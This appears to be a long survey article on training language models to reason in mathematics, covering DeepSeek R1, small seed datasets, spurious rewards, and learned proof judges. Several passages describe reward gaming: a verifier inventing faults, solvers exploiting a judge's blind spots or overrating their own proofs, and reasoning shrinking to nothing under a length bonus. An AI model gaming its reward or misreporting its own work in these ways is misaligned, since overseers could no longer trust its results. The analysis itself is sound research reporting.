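The cold start did not permanently fix the language mixing. In DeepSeek's test of a smaller model that had learned from R1's data, the model's reasoning drifted back into mixed languages during reinforcement learning. A mixed-language solution still earned full reward if the answer was right, so the reward did not reinforce the habit of using one language. DeepSeek therefore added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. On an English question, a chain of thought with 300 English words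 out of 400 would earn 0.75. This kept the language stable, with similar scores in mathematics and slightly lower ones in coding.

### What the base model had already read

R1-Zero's base model was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. DeepSeek writes that this text contained a lot of mathematics and code, including a significant volume of reasoning, which allowed the model to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. This is close to the view that reinforcement learning brings out abilities the model gained in pre-training.

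Some of that text came from other models. DeepSeek used ordinary web pages and e-books and says it did not intentionally add synthetic text. But it found that some pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned indirectly from those models.

The base model's training data ends in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length. OpenAI also kept o1's full reasoning hidden. The data could therefore have included step-by-step answers by earlier models, but not o1's long chains of thought.

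DeepSeek also tested a different base model, Alibaba's Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before o1. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for the ordinary fine-tuned version. Reinforcement learning therefore did not need leaked reasoning from o1 to work. The test does not rule out a contribution from human solutions or the output of older models, since Qwen2-Math's training data could have included large amounts of both.

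The base model may also have seen the test problems. DeepSeek removed any training text that shared a run of ten words or word pieces with a test question or its solution, about six million texts in mathematics alone, but it admits that this would miss a paraphrase. Later competitions give a better test. R1 solved 75% of AIME 2025, which took place after its training, so memorised answers can't explain most of its ability. On the same competition, o1 solved 80% and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this kind of training, solved 13%.

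### OpenAI's claim about human reasoning

OpenAI had made the case against human-written reasoning earlier, when it launched o1 in September 2024. Its announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, credited reinforcement learning with teaching the model to correct mistakes and change approach. An OpenAI researcher made the direct comparison with human writing in a launch video, saying that a model trained to hone its own chains of thought could do better than one given chains written by people. A commentary from that week, *o1 - What is Going On?*, introduced the clip under the heading "We Don't Need Human Examples".

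The researcher gave no figures, so nobody outside the company can tell how many human examples there were, how good they were, or how large the difference was. The claim comes from people who were in a position to know, but it concerns models that are now two years old.

A few weeks later, in an online talk also called *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), Giambattista Parascandolo of OpenAI gave the more modest reason that people "don't really write down their inner monologue anywhere". This leaves open how well a model would learn if mathematicians were paid to record every false start, which would be expensive but possible.

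### What a small seed has to contain

If a few thousand edited examples can change a base model this much, the next step is to find out which part of them matters. Two projects in 2025 used only about 1,000 examples. Both fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an Alibaba model already trained to follow instructions, and neither used reinforcement learning.

For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues started from 59,000 problems and chose 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well presented. A Gemini model wrote the reasoning. The model fine-tuned on these 1,000 examples scored 50.0% on AIME 2024, up from 26.7%. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%, which is one more problem solved, while training on 1,000 picked at random gave 36.7%. For *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues selected 817 problems with long, clear solutions, again mostly written by models, and reached 57.1%.

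These results suggest that careful selection matters more than volume, but volume still helps when the examples are good. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base version of the same 32-billion-parameter model on its 800,000 examples, about half of them mathematical, and got 72.6%. The same base model reached 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps of its own reinforcement learning. For a model of this size, fine-tuning on a stronger model's output worked much better than reinforcement learning alone. Someone has to train that stronger model first, so this method does not help a developer who already has the best one.

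A seed of 1,000 examples probably teaches a way of working, such as taking time, checking results and abandoning a bad approach, since it is too small to teach much mathematics. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues tested this idea in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, also from 2025. Their task was Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can make 38 from 2, 5, 6 and 10 by writing 6 × 5 + 10 − 2.

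Researchers trained two small models of equal size, Qwen2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, with the same reinforcement learning. The Qwen model reached about 60% accuracy and the Llama model about 30%. Before training, the Qwen model already checked its results and backtracked fairly often, while the Llama model rarely did. When the researchers first fine-tuned the Llama model on examples that showed these habits, it improved as much as the Qwen model during reinforcement learning.

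Examples with wrong final answers worked about as well, as long as they showed the same habits. Long examples filled with meaningless text did not help, so length alone was not the cause. This is strong evidence that a seed can work by changing how a model searches.

Countdown is an easy case for this theory because it needs no knowledge beyond arithmetic. In algebraic geometry, a wrong example might demonstrate good reasoning habits but also teach the model a false theorem. Backtracking also can't supply an idea the model has never come across.

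### Practice on a single problem

Reinforcement learning can also work with few practice problems. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one problem, repeated throughout. They report that the model's score on MATH-500, a sample of 500 MATH problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, and that training on a set of 1,200 problems did not produce a higher score.

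Most of that gain came from learning to format answers properly, which a base model can learn from a single problem. The researchers estimated that only 8.6 of the 37.6 points went beyond format corrections.

In *One Sample to Rule Them All*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) extended the experiment to other subjects, starting from Qwen2.5-7B. Each step used 128 copies of one problem with 16 attempts per copy, so the model tried the same problem about 287,000 times over 140 steps. The table gives some results. The last column is the average across mathematics, the natural sciences, engineering, computer science and other subjects.

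| Training | Mathematics | All subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.4% | 6.4% |
| None, but one worked algebra example in the prompt | 21.4% | 19.4% |
| About 8,000 MATH problems | 37.2% | 19.5% |
| 1,389 selected MATH problems | 38.0% | 25.0% |
| One prealgebra problem | 38.0% | 29.2% |
| One geometry problem | 15.5% | 23.8% |
| One problem written by models | 38.3% | 30.8% |

In mathematics, training on one of the best single problems worked as well as training on thousands, but the choice of problem mattered, since training on the geometry problem made the model worse. Choosing the problems also required data. Li and colleagues selected the human-written ones by first training a model on a large problem set and observing how its rewards changed.

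The gains in other subjects are probably weak evidence of better reasoning. The untrained model scored 5.1% in biology, where most questions are multiple choice and guessing would score higher. Adding one prealgebra example to the prompt raised its score to 40.3% without any training, so the model evidently knew a good deal of biology but was failing to answer in a usable form. Training on larger sets of mathematics problems may have given worse results in other subjects because it fitted the model more closely to mathematical answers. Li and colleagues saw signs of such overfitting.

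The best problem asks how many photons of violet light would break all the hydrogen bonds in a short piece of DNA. The researchers produced candidate problems with the help of three strong models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, and used the answers the models agreed on as reference answers. For this problem they trained on the answer 2, but the correct answer is 3. The DNA has 30 bonds at 20 kJ per mole, or 600 kJ per mole in total, and a mole of these photons carries 299.3 kJ, so breaking the bonds takes 2.005 photons, slightly more than two.

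The model with the best average score had therefore trained on a problem whose reference answer was slightly wrong. A model that rounds 2.005 to 2 has still done nearly all the work correctly, but the result suggests that the improvement did not depend much on the reward being right.

### Rewards without information

A 2025 experiment makes this suspicion much stronger. For *Spurious Rewards*, Rulin Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and measured the gain on MATH-500:

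| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The most common answer among the model's own attempts | 27.1 |
| Correct answers to a single problem | 26.0 |
| Wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Chance, whatever the answer | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in a box | 13.8 |

A random reward carries no information about which solutions are better. The researchers traced its effect to the way the training algorithm limits each update, which slightly favours tokens that are already probable. This strengthens whatever the model usually does. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing computer code, even though it can't run the code, and its answers are more accurate when it does. The share of responses that used code in this way rose from 65% to over 90% during training. Models from the Llama and OLMo families, which lack this useful habit, gained little or nothing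 from random rewards.

A second explanation is that the model had memorised test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave the same Qwen model the first 60% of each MATH-500 question. It completed 54.6% of the questions word for word, but none from a test published after the model. The MATH-500 problems were almost certainly in its training text, and perhaps their solutions were too. When the researchers switched to newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards improved the model and random ones did not.

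The two findings cast the most doubt on the earlier results from training on a single problem. Those experiments used Qwen models and relied partly on MATH-500, and in the table above a random reward achieves about four fifths of the gain from one correctly marked problem. A single problem may still be useful for activating skills, but these experiments don't show that a model can learn mathematics from it.

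*s1* and *LIMO* also started from a Qwen model. They did not use rewards, so the experiment with random rewards doesn't apply to them directly. Memorisation might still have raised their scores on older tests, including AIME 2024, whose problems were public before the Qwen model came out. The comparison between selected and random examples is more reliable, because memorisation would have helped both models equally.

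Gandhi and colleagues' result holds up best. Their puzzles were generated, so memorised answers would be of little use. Their finding that models differ in their reasoning habits before reinforcement learning also agrees with *Spurious Rewards*.

For R1-Zero, a large effect of this kind is unlikely but possible. Its base model is not a Qwen model, and it scored even higher on the Chinese olympiad, which took place after the base model's data ended, than on AIME. DeepSeek published no run with random rewards, so it is unknown how much of the rise in its AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9% came from better presentation. R1-Zero also kept improving on the hardest MATH problems, which suggests that much of the rise came from something else.

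### Practice without human problems

All of these models practised on problems that people had written, or that models had written and agreed on. *Absolute Zero*, by Zhao, Wu and colleagues, also from 2025, used no problem set. One language model both sets and solves tasks about short Python programs. It has to predict a program's output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits some examples.

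Python runs the program, so answers can be checked reliably without a human-written answer key. The model receives a higher reward for setting a task that it rarely solves, but no reward for one that it never solves. If it succeeds in one of eight attempts, the reward for setting the task is 7/8. The tasks can become harder as the solver improves, so they serve the purpose of an opponent, which mathematics lacks. Training starts with only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

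Training on these programs also improved the models' scores in mathematics. The average over several mathematics tests rose by 15.2 points, to 39.1%, for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in code, and by 10.9 points, to 38.4%, for the general model of the same size. The code model gained more mostly because it started lower. Gains were greater for larger models and much smaller for a Llama model.

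"Zero data" thus describes only the practice stage. Li and colleagues point out that the method also needs a program outside the model to produce valid answers. Python fills that role for these tasks, as the rules of the game did for Go. *Absolute Zero* used Qwen models, so the doubts raised by *Spurious Rewards* also apply to the mathematics scores in *Absolute Zero*, although its tasks and rewards were genuine.

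Training starts to fail sooner when nothing outside the model checks the answers. In *R-Zero*, published later in 2025, Huang and colleagues trained one copy of a model to write mathematics problems and another to solve them, using the solver's most common answer to each problem as the answer key. Three rounds raised the average mathematics score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model by 6.5 points. But as the problems got harder, the share of correct answer keys fell from 79% to 63%, and further rounds eventually made the solver worse.

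A majority vote among a model's answers is a good substitute for an answer key as long as the model is usually right. But a model needs harder problems to improve, and it is usually wrong on those. People can supply problems whose answers they already know, for example because they built the problem backwards from its solution. A model could do that as well, and a proof checker or a program can confirm the result, but agreement among the model's answers is not enough to confirm it.

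### What moved into pre-training

Comparisons between base models show how much fine-tuning relies on what a model learned in earlier training. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned two Alibaba models of the same size, Qwen2.5 and the older Qwen1.5, on the same *LIMO* examples. Qwen2.5 scored 57.1% on AIME 2024, while Qwen1.5 scored about 10%. The 47-point difference must come from the base models, and Qwen2.5 had been trained on much more text, including much more mathematics.

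DeepSeek had a similar experience with reinforcement learning. Its first attempts, on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, and the models began to repeat themselves as their responses got longer. Models with 32 billion parameters or more did improve, and DeepSeek's researchers concluded that model size was decisive. In their later check, however, Qwen2-Math-7B also improved with reinforcement learning, although it was no larger than the 7-billion-parameter model that had failed. Its pre-training had concentrated on mathematics, so such pre-training probably makes up for some lack of size.

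Gandhi and colleagues continued the Llama model's pre-training on mathematical web text that they had selected and rewritten to contain more checking and backtracking, instead of fine-tuning it on Countdown examples. Reinforcement learning then improved the model about as much as it improved the Qwen model. A developer who tests only the later stages of training would think the base model needed no demonstrations, although it had read many during pre-training.

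Some parts of the seed have substitutes. When a strong base model practises on problems with checkable answers, its filtered attempts can replace human-written worked solutions for fine-tuning. Another model can write the long reasoning that people seldom record. A model can learn to check its work and backtrack from either source, even if the examples reach wrong answers.

R1-Zero still learned its definitions, theorems and standard methods from people, through the web pages and books in its pre-training data. Early, weak forms of the reasoning habits that reinforcement learning strengthened probably came from the same sources. Programs can generate and check certain kinds of problems, but DeepSeek's strongest results still depended on competition questions that people had written and answered beforehand.

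## Written proofs: expert solutions and expert grades

A person or a model has to judge the argument in a proof written in ordinary language. A program can't grade the proof by matching its final answer, because every attempt to prove, for example, that there are infinitely many primes ends with the same conclusion, valid or not. Lean can't check it either, because its steps aren't formal.

Experts can write proofs for the solver to imitate, as in ordinary fine-tuning. They can also grade proofs, usually a model's, and developers can train a judge on the grades. Grading usually takes less work than writing a proof, and a trained judge can score any number of new attempts. But a solver trained on those scores learns whatever the judge rewards, including flawed proofs that the judge scores too highly.

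### Human grades for every step

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes an early judge that OpenAI built from human grades. A model based on GPT-4 wrote solutions to MATH problems. These problems have final answers, but people graded the reasoning by marking each step. A positive mark meant that the step was correct and reasonable, a negative mark meant that it was wrong or unreasonable, and a neutral mark covered ambiguous cases, such as a valid step that was a poor idea. The data set, PRM800K, has 800,000 marks on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

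The researchers mostly showed the graders solutions that the current judge rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, so the judge had to be wrong about at least one step in each. In a smaller simulation, each grade was about 2.6 times as useful when they chose solutions this way instead of at random.

The judge estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies the estimates to score the solution. Ten steps at 98% each give a score of 0.82. If one step drops to 10%, the score falls to 0.08, so a single bad step is enough to give the whole solution a low score. For comparison, the researchers trained a second judge on outcome grades, which record only whether the final answer was right.

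In the tests, each judge picked the solution it rated best from many solutions to the same problem. The judge trained on step grades picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems. On 234 questions from newer science and mathematics exams, it picked a correct one 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the judge trained on outcome grades and 61.3% for a majority vote.

The two judges were trained on different solutions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of step grades. When the researchers trained small judges on identical solutions, using the large judge in place of human graders, step grades still produced better judges. According to Lightman and colleagues, Uesato and colleagues had earlier found little difference on grade school problems, so the advantage may depend on harder problems or more grades.

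The solver in this project was never trained against the judge. According to *VeriGate* (2026), such training is risky because a solver can exploit quirks in a learned step judge without reasoning any better. Step judges also typically fail on problems harder than GSM8K and MATH, according to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025). Human step grades are expensive, and *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to do without them by rewarding a judge only for its verdict on the whole solution, since the judge has to learn to find the bad step to reach the right verdict.

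### DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) used expert grades of whole proofs to train a judge, then used the judge to train a solver. They started with 17,503 contest problems from Art of Problem Solving, favouring olympiads and problems that ask for a proof. A DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds. Mathematical experts then graded a random sample, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error. DeepSeek does not say how many proofs the experts graded.

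The judge, which DeepSeek calls a verifier, reads a proof without seeing a reference solution, lists any faults and gives the proof a score s′. If the expert's score was s, the verifier earns a reward of 1 − |s′ − s|, as long as its report has the right format. The verifier can still earn full reward if it gives a bad proof the right score but lists faults that aren't there.

To close the loophole, experts also graded the verifier's reports, checking whether the faults described in them existed and justified the score. DeepSeek trained a second judge, the meta-verifier, on these grades and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the reports, as measured by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores were no less accurate. The real gain in quality may be smaller, because the verifier was trained to raise the meta-verifier's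 score.

DeepSeek then trained the solver, which has to write a proof followed by an assessment of it. Before this training, the solver tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. For a response in the right format, the reward is

R = 0.76 s + 0.24 (1 − |s′ − s|) m,

where s is now the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the solver gave itself, and m is the quality of the self-assessment, from 0 to 1. A worthless proof that the solver calls perfect earns 0, but the same proof with an accurate assessment earns 0.24. A proof with a small gap earns up to 0.62 if the solver admits the gap and at most 0.50 if it doesn't. Only a correct proof, correctly assessed, earns 1. The solver therefore gains by finding and repairing its own mistakes before it finishes.

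As the solver improved, its errors became harder for people to spot, so DeepSeek automated the grading. The verifier examines each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks the faults it reports. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the reports that give the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it finds no genuine fault in any report, the proof gets 1. DeepSeek sends unclear cases to experts or drops them. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human graders entirely. DeepSeek says the automatic grades agreed well with expert judgment but doesn't give the rate of agreement.

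A verifier can improve from its own grades in this way because many readings catch more flaws than a single reading. If a single reading finds a certain flaw 10% of the time, 64 independent readings would all miss it only about 0.1% of the time. Training on the result teaches the verifier to find in one reading what previously took many. But a proof whose flaw the verifier never finds gets a grade of 1 every time, and more readings can't correct that.

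For the hardest problems, the trained model wrote 64 proofs, examined each 64 times, and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds or until one passed all 64 checks. Human experts graded the final proofs:

| Contest | Result |
|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another |
| Putnam 2024 | 118 of 120 points (best human score: 90) |

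These contests all took place before DeepSeek released the model, so it may have seen some of the solutions. Even so, the results show that a judge built from expert grades can make a solver much better at proofs than rewards for final answers had.

### SU-01: a small model at gold level

Once such a judge exists, other developers can use it without hiring graders. Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026) did this for SU-01, a 30-billion-parameter model, in *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*. They started from a model that already answered mathematics and physics questions well but wrote proofs poorly.

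The mathematics problems used for fine-tuning came from olympiad training materials, forums and books, and most were written by people. The data also included some science, coding and general prompts. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a much larger model than the solver, wrote the responses, including the proofs the solver learned to imitate. In some of the 338,000 examples, the larger model checks or repairs a solution.

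Reinforcement learning had two rounds. The first, of 96 steps, used 8,967 problems and rewarded correct final answers. The second, of 104 steps, added 16,287 problems without a reliably checkable answer, and DeepSeekMath-V2 graded every solution 1 or 0. The researchers turned some failed attempts into repair exercises. They also stored rare successes and trained the solver on them again.

At test time, SU-01 can write a proof, check it and revise it repeatedly. It accepts a proof that passes this check five times in a row. The table shows the scores after each stage on Google DeepMind's IMO-AnswerBench, which tests final answers, and on the two halves of IMO-ProofBench, each with 30 proof problems.

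| Stage | Final answers | Easier proofs | Harder proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 69.2% | 33.8% | 6.2% |
| After fine-tuning | 59.8% | 57.6% | 14.8% |
| After practice on final answers | 77.2% | 76.7% | 25.2% |
| After practice with the proof judge | 77.5% | 77.1% | 38.1% |
| With checking and revision | – | 91.0% | 49.5% |

Fine-tuning made the model better at proofs but worse at final answers. Training on final answers then improved the proofs as well, even though proofs were not graded in that round. The proof judge helped only with the harder problems, where a proof with a correct conclusion is presumably more likely to contain a gap. These gains do not isolate each stage's effect, because the researchers ran the stages in only one order and each built on the last.

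Reinforcement learning let SU-01 catch up with DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the much larger model it had learned to imitate. On the harder proofs, SU-01 scored 14.8% after imitation and 38.1% after reinforcement learning, compared with 34.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. This is modest evidence that a model can surpass its teacher, because the final margin is worth about one problem out of 30 and a model graded the proofs.

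On the 2025 Olympiad problems, SU-01 scored 21 points in a single attempt and 35, exactly the gold threshold, with checking and revision. On the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, it scored 15 and 35, and the best of 340 human contestants also scored 35. An automatic grader marked the single attempts. For the higher scores, three olympiad gold medallists graded each proof, and the lowest grade counted.

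Developers can benefit from expert grades they never see. Li, Zhan and colleagues report no new human grades for training SU-01, but the model still depends on the experts who graded proofs for DeepSeek, because their judgment shaped the reward model. Their judgment probably also shaped the fine-tuning examples, since DeepSeek trained V3.2-Speciale with similar proof rewards.

### What Google and OpenAI disclosed

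In July 2025, before either of these open projects appeared, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a model that had solved five of that year's six Olympiad problems in ordinary language. Neither model used tools or internet access, according to Simon Willison's weblog.

Google DeepMind's *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025) credits two researchers with leading work on "training data and expert evaluation". Google DeepMind trained the model with new reinforcement learning methods on data that included theorem proving. It also gave the model "access to a curated corpus of high-quality solutions" and general tips on Olympiad problems. The wording leaves open whether the model trained on the corpus or consulted it while solving problems, and whether the experts graded proofs for training or only for testing.

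The corpus may not have mattered much. According to The Decoder, DeepMind researcher Vinay Ramasesh said that a version with no Olympiad problems or special instructions could still win gold with the same score. If so, the final, contest-specific preparation was unnecessary, though expert proofs could still have contributed a lot earlier in training.

OpenAI attributed its result to general-purpose reinforcement learning, including progress on tasks whose results are hard to verify. Neither company has disclosed how many expert solutions or grades it used, or what judged the proofs during training. Their results show that a language model can write gold-level proofs without Lean, but not how much expert material this takes. DeepSeekMath-V2 and SU-01 provide more information about this, although DeepSeek also didn't report how many grades it used.

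### Fitting the judge to the solver

A judge trained on one model's mistakes may miss another's. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, tested this at Meta by training a 32-billion-parameter judge on answers from the 1.7-billion-parameter solver it would later reward. A third model labelled 18,774 of the solver's answers as right or wrong, and the judge was trained to predict these labels. The solver then trained on 3,000 problems, using the judge's rewards instead of reference answers.

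| Judge | Solver's average on five competitions |
|---|---|
| None (solver before training) | 35.2% |
| The solver's own base model | 38.8% |
| Large judge, no special training | 41.9% |
| Large judge, trained on other models' answers | 40.4% or 41.1% |
| Large judge, trained on the solver's answers | 43.4% |

Training the judge on another model's answers made it slightly less useful than not training it. The differences among the large judges are small, but they are consistent with DeepSeek's decision to keep updating its verifier as the solver improved. These problems all have final answers, so the pattern may not hold for proofs.

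Checking a solution separately from writing it can help even when the same model does both. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system in which one part writes a solution, another checks it and a third revises it. All three use Gemini. The researchers had noticed that a model could find flaws it had missed while writing if it saw the finished solution without the reasoning that produced it. They suggest that the model may miss these flaws at first because training rewards bluffing, or because a long chain of thought makes a wrong conclusion seem better supported than it is.

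Human experts gave Aletheia a score of 93% on the harder half of IMO-ProofBench. Aletheia can also decline to answer when its verifier does not approve a solution. On a set of PhD-level exercises, it returned solutions to fewer than 60% of the problems, and a little over 82% of those solutions were correct. The rest were wrong even though the verifier had approved them.

Research-level proofs may cite a real paper for a theorem it doesn't contain, an error that is rare in contests. Feng and colleagues found that training Aletheia to search the web greatly reduced citations of invented papers but left these subtler errors. DeepSeek's grading rules avoid the problem by requiring a proof of every result cited from the literature, which is reasonable for a contest but would be impractical for most research papers.

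### How often flawed proofs pass

In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) measured how often judges make mistakes on proofs. They started from a general model with 550 billion parameters and made two specialists. They fine-tuned the first on 414,890 examples written by a DeepSeek model, about 70% of which were assessments of proofs or of other assessments. They trained the second by reinforcement learning with a proof reward in the style of DeepSeek's.

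Each model judged 300 proofs eight times. A jury of three other companies' models provided the reference grades, and a proof counted as correct only if it got full marks.

| Judge and rule for accepting a proof | Flawed proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| General model, all 8 judgments | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Reinforcement learning specialist, all 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Fine-tuned specialist, all 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
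| Both specialists, all 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Both specialists, at least 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |

No rule did well on both counts. NVIDIA chose the strictest for its search, where a rejected proof can still be revised but an accepted one can end the search. In reinforcement learning, rejecting a correct proof does more harm, because the update can make the model less likely to produce that proof.

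Even with the strictest rule, two of the 25 accepted proofs (8%) were ones the jury had marked down. The table gives 1.1% because it divides those two by the total number of flawed proofs. One of the two proofs had only a minor formal defect. The other got zero from the jury because it relied on an invalid symmetry argument about permuting columns, and a counterexample refuted its conclusion. All three NVIDIA models had given that proof full marks in all eight judgments, so more votes from the same models would not have helped.

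The weaker the solver, the larger the share of rewarded proofs that are flawed. Suppose a solver writes a correct proof 2% of the time, and the fine-tuned specialist judges its attempts with the error rates above. The judge would correctly accept about 0.6% of all attempts and wrongly accept 4.4%, so almost nine out of ten rewarded proofs would be flawed. If the solver were right half the time, only one in eight would be. The real shares would probably be lower, because the 300 test proofs were unusually convincing. A good seed for the solver therefore also makes the judge's rewards more trustworthy.

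Different models on a jury can still make the same errors. At the 2026 Olympiad, both NVIDIA's judges and the outside jury gave NVIDIA's system about 32 points, while the official graders gave it 30. SU-01's failed solution to the last problem of the 2025 Olympiad also contains an invalid step that permutes columns. Both systems learned from DeepSeek models and may have picked up this error from them, but it may simply be an easy mistake to make.

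### Learning the judge's blind spots

The judge made these errors on proofs that nobody had optimised to score well with it. In training, the solver makes thousands of attempts, and any flaw that earns a reward becomes more common, so even a judge that is usually right can make the solver worse. In one of Aggarwal and colleagues' experiments, the judge was a small model that compared final answers with reference answers, and it agreed with people on 83% of a deliberately difficult test. Training with this judge lowered the solver's average score from 13.3% to 9.5%, while training with a stronger judge that agreed with people 95% of the time raised it to 31.8%. On problems with simpler answers, the two judges worked about equally well.

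Training can also degrade whatever the judge does not read. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports training a general assistant against a judge that read its responses but not the hidden reasoning behind them. With a bonus for short reasoning, the average length of that reasoning fell from 6,020 characters to zero, while the judge's score improved. A milder length target still lowered the model's AIME score by more than 25 points. This judge did not grade proofs, but a solver could similarly drop routine steps if a proof judge only skimmed them.

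Some defences are simple but don't help against subtle mathematical errors. SU-01's developers replaced any response that had broken formatting or severe repetition before the judge could score it. *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instructs its judge to disregard any text in a proof that addresses the judge.

A judge can also output its confidence, so that doubtful verdicts count for less. With such a judge, the solver in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) improved from 72.2% to 76.8% on MATH-500, close to the 76.9% it reached with an answer key. The same type of judge without this weighting gave 75.5%, a difference small enough to be chance. On the harder AIME 2025, the solver scored 10.8% with the judge and 13.1% with the answer key. Both benchmarks use problems with final answers. For proofs, weighting by confidence would not help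 when the judge is confident in a wrong verdict.

Giving the judge a correct solution seems more promising. In Aggarwal and colleagues' tests, access to a reference answer made an untrained judge 16% more accurate. *Incentivizing Self-Learning* does this for textbook proofs, and tells the judge to accept a different method if the reasoning is valid. Expert proofs then help train the solver without it imitating them, so it can still use other methods. This approach doesn't work for open problems, because they have no known proof to give the judge.

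## Which stage the ability comes from: the controlled experiments

A finished system's score doesn't show which stage of training its ability came from. To separate the stages, researchers compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning, or control all of its earlier training data. Six such studies appeared between April 2025 and October 2026. Some found that reinforcement learning enabled models to solve almost no new problems, while others found that it enabled them to solve problems they previously had almost no chance of solving.

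### Base models given many attempts

In April 2025, Yue and colleagues gave base models and their trained versions up to 1,024 attempts at each problem in six mathematics sets, ranging from GSM8K to AIME. The base models were Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Most of the trained versions came from another project, which had applied GRPO directly to the base models, without supervised fine-tuning first, and rewarded only correct answers.

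The trained models clearly beat the base models when each had one attempt per problem. The base models caught up between tens and hundreds of attempts, and usually then moved ahead. On a set of university-level questions, the largest base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Two other trained models, known for strong AIME results, started up to 30 points ahead of their base models and still fell behind. On AIME 2024, the trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once, while its base model solved those 19 and four more.

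Imitation had the opposite effect. DeepSeek had fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on long solutions by R1, and this distilled model scored well above its base model at every number of attempts tested. Training on a stronger model's solutions apparently taught the smaller model methods that reinforcement learning had not.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 olympiad-level problems, and tested it on 821 others as training went on:

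| Training steps | Training problems, one attempt | New problems, one attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps brought most of the improvement on new problems and barely lowered the score at 256 attempts. The next 300 steps raised the one-attempt score by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on new ones, while the score at 256 attempts fell by more than 4. Some of the lost variety may therefore come from training too often on the same 2,000 problems.

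Changes to the algorithm made little difference. Six versions of reinforcement learning, including GRPO, all scored between 67.0% and 69.7% on the new problems at 256 attempts. Sampling 32 rollouts per problem instead of 8 helped slightly. Adding a drift penalty left the score at one attempt about the same but made the score at 128 attempts much worse, although such a penalty might be expected to preserve variety. Raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's closed only part of the gap between the two.

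### Guesses, short training and familiar problems

Some successes at large k could be lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues removed the AIME problems that the base model occasionally answered correctly without reasoning, which left 18 of 30. The pattern stayed the same. They then read every solution with a correct answer to the hardest remaining problems. The base model had a valid solution to five of six, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model had one to four of six.

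These are small numbers, and a valid solution is harder to recognise than it seems. Yue and colleagues print two of the base model's AIME solutions as examples of correct reasoning. In one, the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the final answer, 73, is right. Base models also overtook their trained versions on programming, where this objection is weaker because a program that passes all its tests is rarely a guess.

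A more serious objection is that the training was short. The run in the table made about 460,000 attempts, compared with R1-Zero's 5.3 million. Each training problem got about 230 attempts, fewer than the 256 that the base model got on each test problem. If the model solved a problem once in 1,000 attempts, it had only a 21% chance of earning a reward on it during the run. The run was therefore unlikely to teach the model to solve such problems, except through practice on easier ones. Longer training did lower the score at 256 attempts, but it used the same problems.

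The base models may also have learned the material too well for reinforcement learning to add anything. Qwen2.5-7B solved 96% of MATH-500 within 256 attempts, so there was almost no room for improvement. This objection is weaker for the olympiad-level problems, where the base model failed on 31% and training still brought no gain at 256 attempts. But nobody outside Alibaba knows what the Qwen models were trained on, so an experiment with these models can't settle the question.

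### Controlling what the model reads

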